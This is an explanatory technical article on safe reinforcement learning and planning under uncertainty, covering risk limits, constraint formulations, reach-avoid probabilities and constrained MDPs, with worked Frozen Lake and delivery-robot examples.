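# Safe reinforcement learning and planning under uncertainty: reaching goals while avoiding unsafe states

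## The problem and the terms it needs

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how an agent can do a job well without causing serious harm along the way. An agent is anything that repeatedly chooses an action and observes what follows, such as a warehouse robot, the control software of a car, or a program that sets drug doses. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment. Its examples of constraints include a minimum distance between a self-driving car and its surroundings, an altitude corridor for a drone, and a torque limit that a robot arm must never exceed, because exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. Planning under uncertainty is a neighbouring field that deals with the same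 kind of choice when the probabilities of all the results are known in advance.

In both fields, the agent's actions have partly random effects. For example, a robot's wheels may slip, or a patient may react badly to a normal dose. An agent can therefore choose sensibly at every step and still end up in an unsafe state.

### States, actions and policies

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, including a starting state, a set of actions available in each state, and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1 over all possible next states.

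The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, a robot may be more likely to stall after a long climb because its battery is low. The modeller can make the assumption hold by including the battery level in the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that adding information to the state always works, at worst by including the whole past, although the model may then become too large to work with.

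Unsafe states are those the agent should never enter, or should enter only very rarely. The designer has to mark these states, because the mathematics does not determine which ones are unsafe. If the designer forgets to mark a hazard, no method that relies on the model can detect it.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or the probabilities of its actions if it chooses partly at random. The simplest policies depend only on the present state. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), uses a wider definition in which the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. According to the tutorial, a policy needs only the present state to collect as much reward as possible in an MDP. The past can matter when there is a limit on risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic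 Safety in MDPs*, by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which a risky action is acceptable if the agent began cautiously but not if it began with a gamble, even though the agent is in the same state both times.

A run is one passage through the model, from the starting state until the task ends. Other names for it are episode, trajectory and path. Once the policy is fixed, every run has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In an example from Goodall and colleagues, the first action leads to a particular state with probability 0.7, the policy then picks a particular action with probability 0.4, and that action leads to a particular next state with probability 0.5, so a run begins this way with probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14. A policy's violation probability is the total probability of all the runs that ever enter an unsafe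 state. The risk limit is the highest violation probability that the people responsible will accept for a whole run.

The agent's task is usually modelled as a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. A policy's quality is its expected total reward, the average over all the runs it could produce. Many methods also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step before it arrives, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which encourages the agent to reach it sooner. Without discounting, and with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal. Control engineers use the same set-up but call the agent a controller and its environment a plant, and they minimise costs instead of maximising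 rewards.

### Planning and learning by trial

If the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to list, a computer can calculate a good policy. Dynamic programming, the classic technique, estimates how good each state is from how good its possible successors are, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. No robot has to move during the calculation, so planning itself harms nobody. But the plan's safety depends on the accuracy of the model. A plan calculated to keep the chance of a fall below one in a hundred can be relied on to do so only if the transition probabilities are right.

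More often the probabilities are unknown, and reinforcement learning is designed for this case. In their classic survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe it as the problem of an agent that learns how to behave through trial and error in a changing environment. In Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, the agent estimates, for each pair of state and action, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves the estimate for the state and action it just left towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the best action in the new state, so it never needs the transition probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which makes the approach usable when there are too many states to list.

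Planning and learning overlap. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from experience and then plans with those estimates, often alternating between the two. Trial and error is hard to reconcile with safety because an agent learning from its own experience finds out that an action is dangerous only when something goes wrong.

### What randomness changes

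When nothing is random, a plan is a list of actions, and following it once shows whether it passes through an unsafe state. When actions have random effects, the same list can lead to many different states, so the agent needs a policy that tells it how to respond in each one. The safety of a policy is then measured by the probability that it leads to an unsafe state. Sometimes no policy can make this probability zero, and sometimes the only policies that can are useless.

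Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a small test problem from a software library for reinforcement learning, shows the difficulty well. A player crosses slippery ice towards a goal. By default, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3, but never backwards. The smaller of the two ready-made maps has sixteen squares, where S is the start, G the goal, F frozen ice and H a hole:

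```
SFFF
FHFH
FFFH
HFFG
```

A player who steers up at every step never falls into a hole but never reaches the goal either. From the top row, steering up can only bump the player into the edge or slide them sideways, and that row has no holes.

A player who does try to reach G must pass through one of the two middle squares of the third row, and no way of steering makes either square safe. The right-hand square has a hole beside it. Only steering left rules out a slide into that hole, but one time in three it carries the player up to a square with holes on both sides, where every choice has at least a one-in-three chance of a fall. The left-hand square has a hole above it. Steering down avoids that hole, but one time in three the player slides onto the right-hand square. So on this map, any player who has some chance of reaching G also has some chance of falling into a hole.

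Much of the older theory of planning towards a goal leaves out dead ends, which are states from which the agent cannot reach the goal. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the widely studied stochastic shortest path model assumes the agent can reach the goal from any state, so it cannot represent an aeroplane that flies into a storm and crashes. They propose three classes of Markov decision process (MDP) that allow dead ends and give algorithms for solving them.

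However, a dead end is not always unsafe, and the difference matters when judging safety. A run can end with the agent reaching the goal, entering an unsafe state, or doing neither. Examples of the third outcome are a robot with a flat battery, a player who paces the top row until time runs out, and a program that gives up. The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to 1, so describing a policy requires two of them. An agent with a low violation probability may never reach the goal, and a failure rate of 30% may or may not include unsafe runs.

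A reward function may not distinguish between entering an unsafe state and merely failing to reach the goal. In Frozen Lake, a run on the small map ends when the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has taken 100 steps. The default reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so falling into a hole and running out of steps get the same score. The average reward of a trained policy therefore measures how often it reaches the goal, but not how often it falls into a hole.

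The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) defines it as the probability that, within a fixed time horizon, the system reaches a target set of states before it enters an avoid set. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user sets a threshold p, and the problem is to find the states from which at least one policy achieves a reach-avoid probability of p or more. From any other state, the agent's priority is to maximize this probability.

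Goodall and colleagues make the same distinction using terms from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. A fall violates a safety property at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A missing delivery might still arrive, so without a time limit an observer can never declare it lost. This is a practical reason to give every run a time limit. Where a run ends also matters, because if runs stop at the customer's door, a robot that delivers its parcel and then falls on the way home counts as a success.

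### A delivery robot with two routes

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a delivery robot must choose between two routes. Each run is one delivery. The weather is dry or wet, with probability 0.5 each, and the robot sees which before choosing. The long route goes around a slope. In any weather, it gets the robot to the customer with probability 0.70 and otherwise leaves it stranded but safe. The short route goes down the slope, where the robot may fall, and falling is the unsafe state. The risk limit is 0.05 per run.

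| Weather | Route | Goal | Fall | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Long | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Dry | Short | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Wet | Long | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wet | Short | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

As an MDP, this example has six states: the depot before the robot has looked outside, the depot in dry weather, the depot in wet weather, and the three endings. The only decision is which route to take once the robot has seen the weather. With two kinds of weather and two routes, there are four policies that involve no random choice by the robot. The outcome probabilities for each policy are averages over the weather. For example, the policy "short only when dry" reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.83 and leads to a fall with probability 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

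| Policy | Goal | Fall | Stranded | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Always short | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | No |
| Short only when dry | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Short only when wet | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

A robot that maximizes only deliveries will always take the short route and fall more than twice as often as the limit allows. Banning falls entirely would force it to take the long route every time, since the short one carries some risk even in dry weather. Compared with "short only when dry", always taking the long route results in two fewer falls and thirteen fewer deliveries per hundred runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fall does to the robot and to anyone below it, which these numbers don't measure. The fall probability under "short only when dry" is 0.03 below the limit, so a policy that also takes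 the short route on some wet runs can make more deliveries while staying within the limit.

All of this assumes that the robot has the table of probabilities. Suppose instead that it must learn by trial, with a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. It uses a common exploration method called ε-greedy, which picks a route at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the route that looks best so far. With ε = 0.1 and two routes, the robot takes the route that currently looks worse in 5% of runs. Even if it favoured the long route in all weather, it would fall with probability 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006 per run. But the short route earns more in both kinds of weather, so as the robot learns to deliver more often, it comes to favour that route and its violation probability rises to 0.95 × 0.12 = 0.114.

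People who build such agents have three kinds of tool against this. In constrained optimisation, the agent maximises reward subject to a cap on some expected total cost, where a fall might count as a cost of 1. Kushwaha and colleagues treat the resulting model, the constrained Markov decision process, as the usual framework for the field. A shield checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the dangers and blocks or replaces those it does not allow, without changing the agent's objective. It works with any policy, but as Heck and colleagues observe, a shield that blocks every action with even a tiny risk may block most of them. Testing means running the finished agent many times and counting the deliveries, the falls and the runs that end in neither. It requires no model of the dangers, but learning much about rare falls takes a great many runs, and the results hold only for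 conditions like those of the test.

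## Choosing the safety limit

The delivery robot's risk limit of 0.05 caps the fraction of runs that include a fall. Many published methods instead limit other quantities, such as the average number of unsafe steps in a run, and a policy can meet one kind of limit while badly breaking another. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common formulations and prove which can be converted into which. The table below groups the main ones and adds conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which Kushwaha and colleagues list among the risk-sensitive criteria. In the formulas, cₜ is the nonnegative cost at step t, C is the total cost of a run, E is the average over all the runs a policy could produce, and Pr is a probability.

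| Limit | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | Averaged over all runs, the total cost is at most d |
| Violation probability | Pr(run enters an unsafe state) ≤ δ | At most a share δ of runs ever enter an unsafe state |
| Limit at every step | Pr(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t | No step ever costs more than the threshold for that step |
| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | Over the worst share α of runs, the average total cost is at most d |
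| Certain avoidance | Pr(run enters an unsafe state) = 0 | No run enters an unsafe state |

### What each limit permits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the expected total cost. According to Wachi and colleagues, this kind of limit is popular partly because total cost has the same structure as total reward, so the same mathematics applies to both. It suits wear, energy use and other resource use, where low totals in some runs make up for a high total in another. If the cost represents injuries, however, the same averaging lets many harmless runs offset a terrible one.

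A limit on the violation probability, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint, applies to the share of runs with any unsafe step. A run in which a robot spends one step in a forbidden area therefore counts the same as one in which it spends 500 steps there. Once inside, the agent gains nothing under this limit by leaving quickly, whereas under a cost limit that adds 1 for every unsafe step, leaving quickly keeps the total lower. Wachi and colleagues describe joint chance constraints as hard to optimise directly, and most of the work they survey relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

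A limit at every step rules out a single large overshoot, which a limit on the average could allow. It suits torque and speed, and the threshold can change during a run, as a speed limit does along a road. However, the agent can stay just below the threshold for the whole run, so the limit does not control harm that builds up. A designer can combine limits to control both overshoots and accumulated harm. Kushwaha and colleagues sketch a treatment planner in which every dose must stay below a maximum and the probability of death must stay below δ.

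CVaR is useful when harm varies in severity and rare disasters matter most. Suppose a steady policy has a cost of 1 in every run, while an erratic policy has a cost of 100 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the average cost over the worst 5% of runs, which is the CVaR at α = 0.05, is 1 for the steady policy and 20 for the erratic one. The usual formula is CVaR_α(C) = min over z of (z + E[max(C − z, 0)]/α), where C is the cost of a run and the best z is the cost that separates the worst share α of runs from the rest.

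Certain avoidance leaves no room for trade-offs, so it would confine the delivery robot to the long route.

### Which limit implies which

If costs arise only in unsafe states, a policy that is certain to avoid those states meets every other limit in the table. The reverse holds for a cost limit of exactly zero, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if the probability of a run having any cost is zero.

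A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the violation probability. Every run that enters an unsafe state contains at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps is at least as large as the share of runs that contain any. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The argument requires undiscounted costs. The reverse does not hold. If 1% of runs enter an unsafe state and stay there for 100 steps, the violation probability is 0.01 but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1.

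The two quantities are equal when a run can contain at most one unsafe step. A fall ends the delivery robot's run, so with a cost of 1 for a fall and no discounting, a cost limit of 0.05 allows the same policies as a risk limit of 0.05. In other problems, a modeller can get the same result by recording in the state whether a violation has already happened and assigning a cost only to the first violation.

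CVaR is never smaller than the expected cost, so a limit of d on CVaR guarantees an expected cost of at most d. It also guarantees that no more than a share α of runs cost more than d. CVaR equals the expected cost when α = 1 and approaches the cost of the worst run as α shrinks. When harm is all or nothing, CVaR gives the designer little information beyond the probability of harm. If a fall has a cost of 1 and a probability p below α, CVaR is p/α. For the policy "short only when dry", that is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

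Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a cap on each run's total cost into a limit at every step. The agent tracks how much of the cap is left and uses that as the limit for its next action. If the cap is 10 and the run has already cost 7, the next action may cost at most 3. With discounting, the agent also divides the remainder by γ after each step. Wachi and colleagues consider limits at every step easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice.

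### Mistakes with small numbers

Suppose an engineer accepts a risk of 0.001 at each step, and a run has 1,000 steps. If every step carries that risk regardless of what came before, a run stays safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the violation probability is about 0.63. To keep it to at most 0.05, the engineer can divide 0.05 by 1,000 and allow a risk of 0.00005 per step. This limit holds even if the steps depend on one another, by Boole's inequality.

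Some methods limit the share of runs that are unsafe at each step, which is an even looser guarantee. If that share is 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the violation probability could be as low as 0.001, if the same runs are unsafe throughout, or as high as 1, if every run is unsafe at exactly one step.

Risk builds up across runs in the same way. Under "short only when dry", the delivery robot falls in 2% of runs, so the chance of at least one fall in 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Someone who cares about the total risk over a year of operation, or across a fleet, should set a limit on that total first and then calculate the limit for a single run.

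Discounting causes a different error. As Goodall and colleagues point out, a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066 to the total cost, so a policy that is certain to fail at that step still meets a discounted cost limit of 0.01. When runs have a fixed maximum length, the designer can avoid this by discounting rewards but not costs.

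A large cost limit may not restrict the violation probability at all. In Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, a common limit is 25. Its navigation tasks have runs of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each collision. A robot that collides 25 times in every run meets the limit with a violation probability of 1. A robot that collides 250 times in a tenth of its runs and never in the others also meets the limit, but its violation probability is 0.1. If each unsafe step costs 1, an undiscounted cost limit restricts the violation probability only when the limit is below 1.

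Designers must also decide whether the limit applies during training or only afterwards. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for cumulative cost limits are usually designed to meet them only after training, while algorithms for limits at every step are typically designed to keep the agent safe during training as well. An agent that learns on a real robot needs to be safe from its first run, but for one that trains in simulation, it may be enough that the finished policy meets the limit.

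### Rules about the order of events

Some safety rules depend on what has already happened. For example, a hospital robot may be allowed to enter a ward only after visiting a disinfection point. Simply marking the ward as safe or unsafe can't express this rule, because the robot could then enter either at any time or never.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. It has operators for time as well as "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p means that p holds at some step from now on, and X p means that p holds at the next step. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q eventually holds and that p holds at every step before then.

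Let A be the disinfection point and B the ward. The rule "never enter B before visiting A" can be written as (not B) W A, where W is the "weak until" operator. This formula holds if the robot stays out of B until it visits A, or if it never enters B at all. The formula (not B) U A also requires the robot to visit A eventually, so a robot that stayed in its dock all day would break it. Goodall and colleagues use U in an example where a robot must not press a button until it has collected three items, which fits because collecting the items is part of the task. In a pure safety rule, U would count a failure to finish the job as a safety violation, so Goodall and colleagues leave U and F out of the part of the language they use for safety.

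A computer can translate each safety rule in LTL into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state according to what happens at each step. The automaton for the ward rule has three states:

| Current state | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

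The modeller then builds a larger MDP, called the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a robot state s and an automaton state q. When the robot takes action a, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s′ | s, a) if the automaton goes from q to q′ when the robot arrives in s′, and with probability 0 otherwise. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching any pair that contains "Violated". Every method for avoiding unsafe states therefore works on the product, and the safest policy can choose each action using only the current pair.

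Tracking rules with automata makes the model larger. One rule with a three-state automaton can triple the number of states, and ten such rules can multiply it by 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

### Should the limit be zero?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that positive cost limits are wrong for critical hazards. They accept such limits for battery use or wear, but see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of failure where any cost means a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. They also object that a positive limit confuses what people want from the agent with a setting that engineers tune to make training work.

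*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) provides evidence for that second point. It follows a standard practice of giving harder tasks looser limits: 20 for Goal, in which a simulated robot drives to a target; 35 for Push, in which it moves a box; and 40 for Button, in which it must press the right button. The limit for Button is twice the limit for Goal, although collisions are not twice as acceptable there. But when the limit was set to 20 for every task, performance on Push and Button collapsed for every method tested. On Push, the average reward of an agent trained on the true costs fell from 4.77 to 1.81. The experiment therefore also supports the opposite side, because it shows that strict limits can stop current methods from doing the task.

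One reason to accept some risk is that eliminating it is often impossible. Goodall and colleagues say that guaranteed safety can be too strict a requirement in practice, because the agent may not know the probabilities, may rely on approximations, or may not see the whole situation. Sometimes even an agent with perfect knowledge can't avoid risk. In one of their examples, the only available first action breaks a rule with probability 0.3, so no policy can obey the rule with probability above 0.7. In other cases, as on the Frozen Lake map, the agent can eliminate risk only by giving up the goal.

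Wagner and colleagues argue convincingly that zero can still be the target even if it is unattainable. They prove that, in MDPs with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their training method approaches the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, and then the highest reward available at that cost. They apply the limit only to the finished policy and assume that accidents during training happen in simulation or another controlled setting.

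The strongest objection to aiming for the lowest possible risk is that it gives safety absolute priority, however small the risk and however valuable the goal. The delivery robot would have to take the long route even if the short one caused a fall only once in a million runs. An ambulance service that followed this principle would never send out an ambulance, because driving to a patient always carries some risk of a crash.

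The objection to positive limits is strongest when engineers chose a number of collisions because training succeeded with it, and weaker when they justified a risk limit by comparing the harm of a fall with the value of a delivery. The limit should be zero when a useful policy can meet it, for example when the control software can enforce a maximum torque at every step. Otherwise, the designer should state a positive violation probability, the period it covers and the reasons for it.

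### When nobody can write the cost down

Some harms are hard to put into a formula. Passengers can tell when a car is uncomfortably close to a lorry, but they may be unable to define "too close" for every speed and road. Researchers have tried to learn a measure of such harms from people's judgements or from examples of safe behaviour.

Li and colleagues' method requires judgements of which of two runs is safer and whether each run is acceptable. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a learned cost Ĉ and sets the probability that someone prefers run 1 to run 2 at 1/(1 + e^−(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁)). This probability approaches 1 as the cost of run 1 falls further below that of run 2. Training also pushes the learned cost below 0 for acceptable runs and above 0 for unacceptable ones, and the agent must then keep its average learned cost at or below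 0.

Li and colleagues found that this standard approach underestimates danger. Comparing runs shows which is worse, but not by how much. True costs often have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit more. The learned costs were spread too evenly, so their average was too low. To correct this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", which pushes the learned cost of unacceptable runs above a positive number such as 1 instead of just above 0. During training, they adjust this number so that the predicted share of unacceptable runs matches the share in newly labelled runs.

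| Task | Cost limit | True cost, standard model | True cost, Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

Agents trained with the standard model broke the true limit on all three tasks, although their average learned cost was close to the required 0 on Goal and below it on Button. The model's accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since on Button it was 82%, slightly above the corrected method's 80%. Anyone using a learned cost should therefore check the average true harm on separate runs, not only whether the model ranks or classifies runs correctly.

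These results probably overstate how well the approach works. In the robot and driving tests, a program generated the labels from the true cost, so they contained none of the mistakes or disagreements that people would introduce. Only a preliminary experiment with a language model used labels from people.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses examples instead. For each task, people steered a simulated robot by keyboard to record 40 demonstrations, none of which incurred any cost. The learning agent receives the task reward but not the cost signal. A neural network estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations. Training penalizes the agent in unfamiliar states and keeps its estimates of the reward it can earn from them low.

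In PointGoal, a task where a robot drives to a target past obstacles, this reduced the average cost to 34, compared with 49 for an agent trained without a safety limit. The reward fell from 27 to 5, while the human demonstrators earned 11 at zero cost. Costs fell more on the other three tasks, by 76% to 92%, but the agent's average reward was negative on two of them. Two earlier methods that try to infer the hidden constraint both had an average cost of about 63 on PointGoal in their best settings, more than the agent with no safety limit.

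None of the trained agents matched the demonstrators' zero cost on any task. Forty demonstrations cover only a small part of what a robot may encounter. A state can be missing from them because it is dangerous or because nobody happened to go there. The method treats both cases alike, which may help explain why the agents gave up so much reward and still collided. For hazards that people can name, such as a collision or an excessive dose, an explicit limit is safer than a learned one.

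## Planning when the probabilities are known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate how dangerous each state is before the agent acts. The first number to calculate is the minimum violation probability at the start of a run, which is the risk that remains even if the agent acts as safely as possible throughout. If this probability exceeds the risk limit, no policy can meet the limit, and the designer has to change the limit, the equipment or the task.

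### The lowest achievable risk

Let V(s) be the minimum violation probability from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe state where the run ends. In every other state it satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For each action, the sum averages the risks of the possible next states s′, and the safest action has the lowest average. Since the unknown values appear on both sides, the equation is solved by value iteration. This method sets V to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, then sweeps through the states repeatedly, each time putting the previous sweep's estimates into the right-hand side. After k sweeps, V(s) is the lowest achievable probability of entering an unsafe state within k steps.

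A few sweeps are easy to do by hand on the Frozen Lake map, where the holes are the unsafe states. The table tracks the second-row square between two holes and the two middle squares of the third row.

| Sweep | Square between two holes | Right-hand middle square | Left-hand middle square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.370 | 0.111 | 0.037 |
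| 4 | 0.370 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Final value | 0.393 | 0.179 | 0.107 |

The first sweep gives 1/3 for the square between the holes, the lowest chance of an immediate fall there. Even the safest action on the right-hand middle square leads to that square one time in three, so its estimate becomes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 in the second sweep. The danger reaches the left-hand square one sweep later. The final values for the whole map are multiples of 1/28:

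```
0      0      0      0
1/28   H      11/28  H
2/28   3/28   5/28   H
H      2/28   1/28   G
```

A player in the top row can stay safe forever. From every other square where play continues, even the most careful player has at least a 1 in 28 chance of falling in.

Standard value iteration approaches the true probability of failure from below, so a computer that stops too early understates the risk. Small changes between sweeps do not prove that the estimate is close. Suppose that at each step a machine continues with probability 0.9999, fails with probability 0.00005 and finishes safely with probability 0.00005. It fails in half of all runs, but the first sweep raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.00005, and a program that stops when no estimate changes by more than 0.0001 would stop there. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) calls the standard method unsound for this reason. Sound variants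 also calculate an upper bound, which is needed to support a claim that the risk is low, and stop only when the two bounds are close together.

### The best chance of reaching the goal

The best reach-avoid probability, R(s), follows from almost the same calculation. It is 1 at the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere the agent takes the action with the highest average:

R(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s′)

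From the start of Frozen Lake with unlimited steps, R is 14/17, or about 0.82. The policy that achieves this falls into a hole with probability 3/17, or about 0.18, because a player following it eventually reaches either the goal or a hole.

This calculation has to start from 0. Suppose the computer starts with an estimate of 1 for every square except the holes. Steering up in the top row leads only to top-row squares, which all have an estimate of 1, so their average is 1 and the estimates never fall. They would wrongly imply that a player who paces the top row is certain to reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues describe a method that detects and removes such self-supporting estimates, which they call traps. With this method, a planner can start from any guess, which matters for search methods that rely on an optimistic one.

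For the delivery robot, the two calculations lead to different routes. Always taking the long route gives the minimum violation probability, 0, while always taking the short route gives the best reach-avoid probability, 0.88, with the robot falling in 12% of runs. Neither calculation uses the risk limit of 0.05.

### Dead ends

Many planners minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal instead of maximising the probability of reaching it. This is the stochastic shortest path problem. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever without reaching the goal, so its expected cost is infinite and value iteration does not converge. Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search, which examines only states that look promising, still finds the policy with the lowest expected cost if the agent can avoid every dead end from its starting state. If the agent can't, every policy has an infinite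 expected cost, so the planner can't use expected cost to choose between them.

Kolobov and colleagues propose two ways to handle failure. The first assigns failure a finite penalty D, so the agent gives up and takes the penalty once continuing would cost at least D. Their example is a concertgoer who risks a tight flight connection because missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. The second maximises the probability of reaching the goal and uses cost only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. They recommend this approach for climbing Everest, where failure may mean death.

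Kolobov and colleagues prove that giving dead ends a penalty D leads to the same choices as putting goal probability first, provided D is large enough. With a smaller D, actions with very different chances of reaching the goal can have the same expected cost. In one of their examples, an action that costs 1 reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. With D = 4, the expected cost of the first is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the planner rates the two actions equally. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but in their experiments D = 500 gave the right policy on every problem and was at least ten times faster than putting goal probability first.

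Neither approach is enough for safety, because both treat a stranded robot and a fallen one as the same failure. If travel carries no penalty, both send the delivery robot down the slope in all weather. The designer can penalize falls more than stranding, which amounts to choosing a penalty weight, or state the risk limit directly.

### The best policy within the risk limit

Stating the limit directly gives a CMDP. When the probabilities are available, a computer can solve it by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum of variables while other weighted sums stay within limits. The variables are occupancy measures: x(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. If the run ends at the goal or at the first unsafe state, the program is:

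```
maximise     Σ x(s,a) P(goal | s,a)

subject to   Σ x(s,a) over a = start(s) + Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)
                               for every state s where the run continues
             Σ x(s,a) P(unsafe | s,a) ≤ δ
             x(s,a) ≥ 0
```

Here start(s) is the probability that the run begins in s, and δ is the risk limit. The first constraint, called flow conservation, requires the agent to leave each state as often as it arrives there. The second adds up the chances of entering an unsafe state. Since this can happen only once per run, the total is the violation probability, so this single constraint limits the risk over the whole run.

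Once the computer has found the best x, the agent's policy is to take action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) uses this undiscounted form. Kushwaha and colleagues give a version in which later visits count for less. This is convenient when runs have no natural end, but it no longer limits the violation probability exactly. They credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs with establishing that, in a finite CMDP, some optimal policy depends only on the present state, although it may have to choose actions at random.

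The delivery robot needs four variables, one for each combination of weather and route. Each is the probability that a run has that weather and the robot takes that route.

```
maximise     0.70 dry_long + 0.96 dry_short + 0.70 wet_long + 0.80 wet_short

subject to   dry_long + dry_short = 0.5
             wet_long + wet_short = 0.5
             0.04 dry_short + 0.20 wet_short ≤ 0.05
             all variables ≥ 0
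```

This program is small enough to solve by comparing how many extra deliveries the short route gives per extra fall in each kind of weather. In dry weather, switching to the short route adds 0.26 to the chance of delivery and 0.04 to the chance of a fall, a ratio of 6.5. In wet weather it adds 0.10 and 0.20, a ratio of 0.5. The robot should therefore use the short route on every dry run, which takes up 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 of the limit. The remaining 0.03 allows wet_short = 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. Wet runs have a total probability of 0.5, so the robot takes the short route on 0.15/0.5 = 30% of them.

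| Policy | Goal | Fall | Stranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only when dry | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Short when dry, and with probability 0.3 when wet | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Always short | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |

### Why the best policy tosses a coin

Without a risk limit, an agent never needs to randomise, because it can always take the action with the highest value. With a limit, it may need to, because the limit can fall between the violation probabilities of two policies. Here those probabilities are 0.02 for "short only when dry" and 0.12 for "always short". Choosing the first policy with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3 gives a violation probability of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.05, exactly the limit.

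A single constraint can make randomising necessary, as the robot shows, although Kushwaha and colleagues link it to problems with several constraints. Little randomising is needed, however. In *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With a single risk limit, the agent therefore has to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state.

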